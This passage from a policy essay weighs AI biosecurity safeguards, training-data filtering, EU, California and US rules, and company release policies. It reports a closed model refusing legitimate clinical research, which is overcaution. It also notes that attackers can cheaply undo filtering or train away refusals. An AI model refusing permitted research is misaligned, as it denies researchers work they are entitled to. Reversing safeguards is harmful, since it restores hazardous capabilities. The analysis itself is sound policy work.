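Constantinides concludes that the open models gave answers as good as Opus's for a few pennies each. DeepSeek's best answer took under four minutes and cost five cents, although Kimi K3's best answer cost 99 cents. But at the same effort setting, no open model beat Opus 5, and only Kimi K3 equalled it. One person graded one answer per setting, so differences of five or ten points mean little.

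A single question is enough to prove that Opus 5.5 refused some legitimate clinical research and that good substitutes existed. It can't show how often this happens, and BioTIER is much better evidence of that. It also can't show what the user lost, because nobody knows how good the refused answer would have been. The loss was probably small in this case, since a researcher could switch to DeepSeek or just to Opus 5.

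If the question had been dangerous, the refusal would have given just as little protection, because an attacker could also have switched to an open model. A closed model's refusals do the most good and the most harm on tasks that open models can't yet do. A laboratory question that open models answer with 85% accuracy is a poor candidate for blocking, but a long research project that only the newest closed model can complete may be a good one.

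### Removing hazardous material from training data

A developer that can't control a model after release can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version used a classifier to restore documents it judged harmless in the final training stage.

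The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. They had trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on the public biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. When models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. When they could see the alternatives, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered model, but the drop was smaller than with the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training.

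O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering had only minor effects on general ability and caused no apparent net loss outside biology. They tested ordinary biology with school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the hazardous topics. Much of the lost knowledge that counts as a success for the filter is therefore knowledge a virologist could have used. Filtering means judging dual-use knowledge in each training document instead of in each user's request, at a point when nobody can ask who will use it.

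Filtering training data works only if it removes nearly everything on a topic. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half and also filtered out hazardous material. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained on the full amount.

Later work has confirmed that filtering weakens the targeted skills. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed pieces of text instead of whole documents, and the effect grew with model size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that filtering also weakened the targeted skills of specialised biology models. All their models got better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from 8 million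 to 3 billion parameters, but those trained without viral proteins made only 36% of the usual progress on viral proteins (plausible range 13% to 60%), compared with 99% on other proteins. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, and some other families hardly changed.

The weak point of filtering is that retraining can undo it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on hazardous text, more than ten times as many as models protected by other methods. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with a suitable set of documents could reverse the filtering for under $100 in computing, and doing so for their own largest model cost under $80. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user gives it, and none of their defences withstood that combined with retraining.

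*Mark, Don't Erase (2026)* proposes keeping hazardous knowledge in the model, but labelling hazardous sentences during training and teaching the model to refuse to share what they contain. It reports that models refuse more precisely when they know more about the hazardous subject. This may suit a closed model, but in an open-weight model, anyone who trained away the refusals could still access the knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. An open-weight developer could do this by publishing only the filtered version.

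Undoing the filter took more resources in larger protein models, so the filter may be a more serious obstacle in much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in controlling the data, because their models needed examples from a virus family to perform well on it. For proteins, however, most of the relevant data is already public.

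## Laws, company policies and reporting standards

Every developer deciding whether to release a model works under some rule about how much risk is acceptable. These rules differ in what the developer may count. A *limit* requires the risk to stay below some level, however useful the model is. A *comparison* counts only the marginal risk, which is the risk the release would add. *Weighing* allows a larger benefit to justify a larger risk. Several laws or policies combine these rules.

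### Rules for dual-use research

Biologists have the most experience weighing the benefits of research against its risks. US policy defines dual-use research of concern as work that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety, as quoted in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues. Compliance with the version that the White House science office published in May 2024 is a condition of federal funding. Scientists must notify a review body at their institution if their planned work falls into a listed category. The institution then assesses the risks and benefits and writes a plan to reduce the risks. For work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, the funding department also reviews the proposal before the work begins.

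The department's reviewers ask whether an experiment's benefits to society justify its risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. An experiment can fail the second test even if its benefits are large.

The policy's status is unsettled. On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, an executive order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and required officials to revise or replace the policy.

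Pannu and colleagues recommend that people who evaluate AI models use this experience and test for capabilities, such as the ability to make a pathogen spread more easily, rather than for knowledge of particular organisms. Lists of organisms are easy to follow, but they go out of date and can make people feel safer than they are. Pannu and colleagues would test models before release, starting with anything that could lead to a pandemic, because other biological harms are self-limiting. They hope such narrow testing will avoid holding up beneficial research.

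This proposal draws on biologists' knowledge of what to worry about much more than on their method of weighing benefits against risks. That method is harder to transfer because a review board considers one experiment with a stated purpose in a known laboratory, while a developer releasing a public model would have to consider millions of users whose purposes it doesn't know. Trusted access reduces this difference, since OpenAI can ask an organisation that applies for GPT-Rosalind what it wants the model for.

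### Four sets of rules for AI

Four public documents from Europe and the United States bear on dual-use scores.

| | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | California's SB 53 | US order of 2 June 2026 | US misuse guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act | State law | Binds federal agencies, voluntary for developers | Voluntary draft advice |
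| Trigger | The most advanced models, presumed to be those trained with over $10^{25}$ operations | Training with over $10^{26}$ operations, and extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A classified test of cyber capabilities | A general model that people could foreseeably misuse |
| What developers report | A full risk report to the EU's AI Office, and a summary to the public where necessary | A public framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | Nothing compulsory | Recommended public disclosures |
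| Who decides on release | The developer, though the Commission can restrict or recall a model | The developer | The developer | The developer |

No government approves a release in advance under any of these laws, policies or standards. They differ in what the developer has to show, to whom, and what can happen afterwards.

### The EU Code

The Code's safety chapter mainly sets limits. Companies that sign the Code "will only proceed" with a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", according to the English text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, including help with biological weapons and with major cyberattacks.

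The Code lets each company define what level of risk is acceptable. For those two risks, the company has to set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It also has to leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model, the model improves later, or someone gets around the safeguards. A test result just under the company's limit therefore isn't enough to justify releasing a model.

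Expected benefit appears in the chapter's preamble but isn't part of this test. The preamble encourages companies to develop safeguards that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". That is a reason to prefer a precise classifier to a crude one, but not to accept more risk. The preamble also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess.

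The Code also makes some duties depend on comparisons with other models. For example, a company doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report if the model is about as safe as an accepted reference model, or safer. It also doesn't have to protect a model against theft under the Code if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This second exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little. But it covers more models as more capable open-weight models are released, so a company's duty to protect a model may end within months.

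The reporting duties require more than companies routinely publish. A company has to give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also has to supply every relevant test result, a description of how it got the best performance out of the model, and at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant test. The report is due by the day of release, but the office can allow a delay of up to 15 working days if the company sends an interim version. The public gets at most a summary, without sensitive commercial information or details that could weaken the safeguards.

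Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company has complied with the AI Act. The Code's objectives, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), state that even following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use the stronger powers when those discussions aren't enough. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

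Coverage could become a problem. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. Pannu and colleagues note that the Act also excludes models used only for scientific research, which could include some specialised biology models.

### SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and how the results affect their decisions to release models. They must follow that framework and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no limit on risk, so a company that published a permissive framework and followed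 it would be obeying the law.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

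The last condition means a developer can use this exception to discount what people can already learn from a textbook or website, but not what they can learn from a competitor's chatbot. The baseline therefore doesn't rise each time someone releases a stronger model, which avoids the "boiling frog" effect. A developer could still argue that its model didn't "materially contribute" to an attack if three other models would have given the same answer, but it would have to support that argument with the facts of the case.

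A developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, but within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's future depends partly on Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

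### The June order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers only cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out using these provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

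Under the order, a high score brings a model into the government's review and also makes it a candidate for early use in defence. The government and the developer are to choose partners together, and agencies are to help get covered models, where appropriate, to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order pursues both benefit and security but contains no instruction for comparing them, and it sets no level of risk at which a developer should hold a model back.

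The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The government has stronger tools, such as the export controls it put on two Anthropic models ten days after the order.

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but kept it secret. The Next Web reported that the tests and the threshold are classified. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia attended a meeting in Washington on 4 August to review the draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News reported in *White House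 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. The case for keeping the review procedure secret is much weaker, because attackers would learn almost nothing from knowing who reviews a model, how long the reviewers have and what happens if they object.

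### The misuse guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the second draft of its guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. The draft encourages developers to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds compared with what is already available, and to match their safeguards to it. It also covers measuring misuse risk, holding back a model until that risk is under control, and watching for misuse after release.

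The draft has little authority because it is voluntary and because President Trump, within days of the draft's publication, rescinded the 2023 order that had called for such guidance. The same institute houses CAISI, which tests models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the government still measures dual-use capabilities but has no binding rules on how to respond to the results.

### May benefit justify more risk?

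Most leading developers also have their own rules. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in force in late 2025. The table shows how each version treats expected benefit.

| Company | Version | Main condition for release | Can benefit justify more risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Not under this condition |
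| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025 | Safeguards match the capability level reached | Not under this condition |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | The remaining risk is acceptable | Depends on what the company finds acceptable |
| Meta | 1.1, July 2025 | Risk is no higher than moderate | Benefit counts, but within fixed risk levels |
| xAI | August 2025 | Models meet targets on risk tests | Yes, in some cases |

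xAI gives the clearest yes. It allows that expected benefits may outweigh the risk shown by a particular test, and its example is a model that could be misused for cyberattacks but helps defenders more than attackers. The benefit in this example is a smaller number of catastrophes. That is a much easier case than accepting more risk of an epidemic in return for better cancer drugs, because the harm and the benefit are of the same kind.

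xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, which allows a release only if the risks are acceptable. Its policy fits the Code if "benefit" means less total risk, but it would be difficult to defend if the benefit were faster drug discovery. Meta refused to sign the Code. It has said that it considers both benefits and risks when deciding how to release a model, though its framework still calls for holding back a model whose risk is high and for stopping development if the risk is critical.

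OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a different kind of exception, one that allows weaker safeguards because of what a rival has done, even if their own model has no unusual benefit. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model rated High without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, on the reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

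Anthropic adopted a rewritten policy, Version 3, in February 2026. It relies more on published risk reports and less on fixed safeguards that the company must have in place before it can continue. One of Anthropic's reasons was that a pause by a careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful ones carried on. This treats the company's presence at the frontier as a benefit. The argument may be right, but outsiders can hardly test it, and any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could use it too.

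In practice, benefit has also influenced the choice of safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it widened the safety margin in its cyber classifiers and accepted more false positives "in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available". This inconvenienced one group of users so that everyone else could have access. A company can reasonably allow that while still refusing to accept a higher chance of catastrophe in exchange for benefits.

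### What companies disclose

A rule about acceptable risk is of little use to outsiders if they can't see how a company applied it. STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, lists what a reader needs to know. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the test works, how the evaluators got the best performance from the model, the results, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues consulted experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies when designing it.

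In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the comparison measures how informative they were, not whether any company broke a commitment. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately and resolved disagreements with the third, and the companies had a chance to object.

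For 16 of the 23 criteria that the study compared, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully. For eight of those 16, at least one report met the criterion fully, but individual tests did worse.

| Report | Test or tests | Criteria at least partly met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
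| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The companies often disclosed different things about the same test. Google gave the margin of error for its virology score but left out the experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no margin of error. Google's chart showed only that the new model was better than older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

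The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, using multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. When SecureBio tested the same models in its harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

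All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. Among the missing items, Reed and colleagues single out sample questions, full details of how the evaluators got the best performance from the model, and a concrete statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

### Which gaps prevent a check

The most serious omission is a statement of what would change the conclusion. If a company never commits to a result that would count against release, it can justify going ahead with any score. It can take a low score as evidence that the model is safe, and a high score as evidence that the test is imperfect or that the safeguards are good. OpenAI came closer to meeting this STREAM criterion when it set numerical levels of concern for two of GPT-Rosalind's tests, which it later dropped.

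Details about how the evaluators ran the model matter most when a score is low. A company that relies on a low score to justify weak safeguards has to show that the model had enough time, suitable tools and a good prompt.

Without a sample question, an outsider can't tell what a test is about. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, but not whether they asked for facts, plans or the solution to a practical problem. The size of the test is another limitation. A score near 50% on 33 questions has a standard error of almost nine percentage points, so two models could differ by ten points through luck alone. (In this case the company did disclose the number of questions, which is why anyone can do the calculation.)

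Other gaps are less serious. Knowing how the company recruited its graders makes a result more credible, but seldom changes what it means.

A report that met every STREAM criterion could let outsiders verify that a model is good at virology, but it wouldn't give them enough information to judge whether the company should have released it. The first version of the standard covers written benchmarks and excludes both trials with people and attempts by experts to misuse a model. It also doesn't require reports to include the benefits of a release, the share of dangerous requests that the finished product answers, or the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

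The Code entitles the EU's AI Office to information that outsiders lack, namely the sample questions, the testing details and the conditions under which a company's justification would fail. Companies can therefore produce this information, and they could make much of it public. Publishing one redacted sample question and a sentence about what would have stopped the release would reveal very little to an attacker.

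### Limits or weighing

One argument for strict limits is that a pandemic can't be undone, whereas a company can restore a blocked feature later. Another is that benefits are easy to claim, especially for a company that profits from the release. SecureBio's virologists expected large gains from models that did well on its test, but none of those it asked was using such a model at work. The EU Code and the International AI Safety Report both favor strict limits. The report advises setting a tolerable level of risk before considering marginal risk.

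Defenders of weighing benefits against hazards reply that caution also leads to deaths. If a model would bring a treatment forward by a year, the patients who die during that year matter as much as the victims of an attack, even though no one will ever identify them. Research funders have long accepted this reasoning for experiments with dangerous pathogens. Among developers, xAI comes closest to this view, and it treats refusing harmless requests as seriously as helping with harmful ones. Pannu and colleagues take an intermediate position. They share the concern about lost benefits but would concentrate controls on pandemic risks.

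The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a public release would save 2,000 lives a year through faster research, but would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. Such epidemics would kill an average of 1,000 people a year. Someone who weighs the lives saved against this average would approve the release, but someone who accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of such an epidemic would refuse.

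| Chance of the epidemic each year | Average deaths each year | Lives saved each year | Result of weighing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | Refuse |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Release |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2,000 | Release |

Nobody can currently estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so weighing benefit against hazard gives an answer the evidence doesn't support. This uncertainty is the best practical argument for a limit, but it isn't decisive, because the same uncertain estimate has to be compared with the limit. A limit with a safety margin at least makes clear that doubt counts against release.

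One weakness of a limit is that somebody has to choose the number. A limit of zero would forbid every useful model, and any higher figure implies that some benefit is worth some risk. Supporters of limits therefore also weigh benefit against risk, but they do it once, in advance and for all models, when no particular product is waiting for approval, which is an advantage. The disadvantage is that the same limit applies to a model that might cure a disease and a model that writes slightly better emails, and the second would be allowed even if its risk were just below the limit.

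Research reviewers ask whether there is a safer alternative, and this question often makes it unnecessary to choose between applying the limit and weighing benefits against harms. Suppose that restricting the biology skills in the example to vetted laboratories would preserve 80% of the benefit and leave 5% of the risk. The release would then save 1,600 lives a year and cause an average of 50 deaths a year, and the added chance of an epidemic would be 1 in 200,000. This option satisfies the limit and also has a larger net benefit than the public release, at 1,550 lives a year compared with 1,000.

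The EU Code lists staged access among its possible safeguards, but neither the Code nor SB 53 nor the June order requires a developer to show that no safer form of release would deliver most of the benefit. Adding this requirement would create little extra work, since developers already design several levels of access. It would help least with open-weight models, because vetting ends once the weights are public, and with work by small laboratories and independent researchers who can't pass the vetting. Those cases still require a choice between setting a limit and weighing benefit against hazard, which means deciding who should bear the consequences of a mistake.
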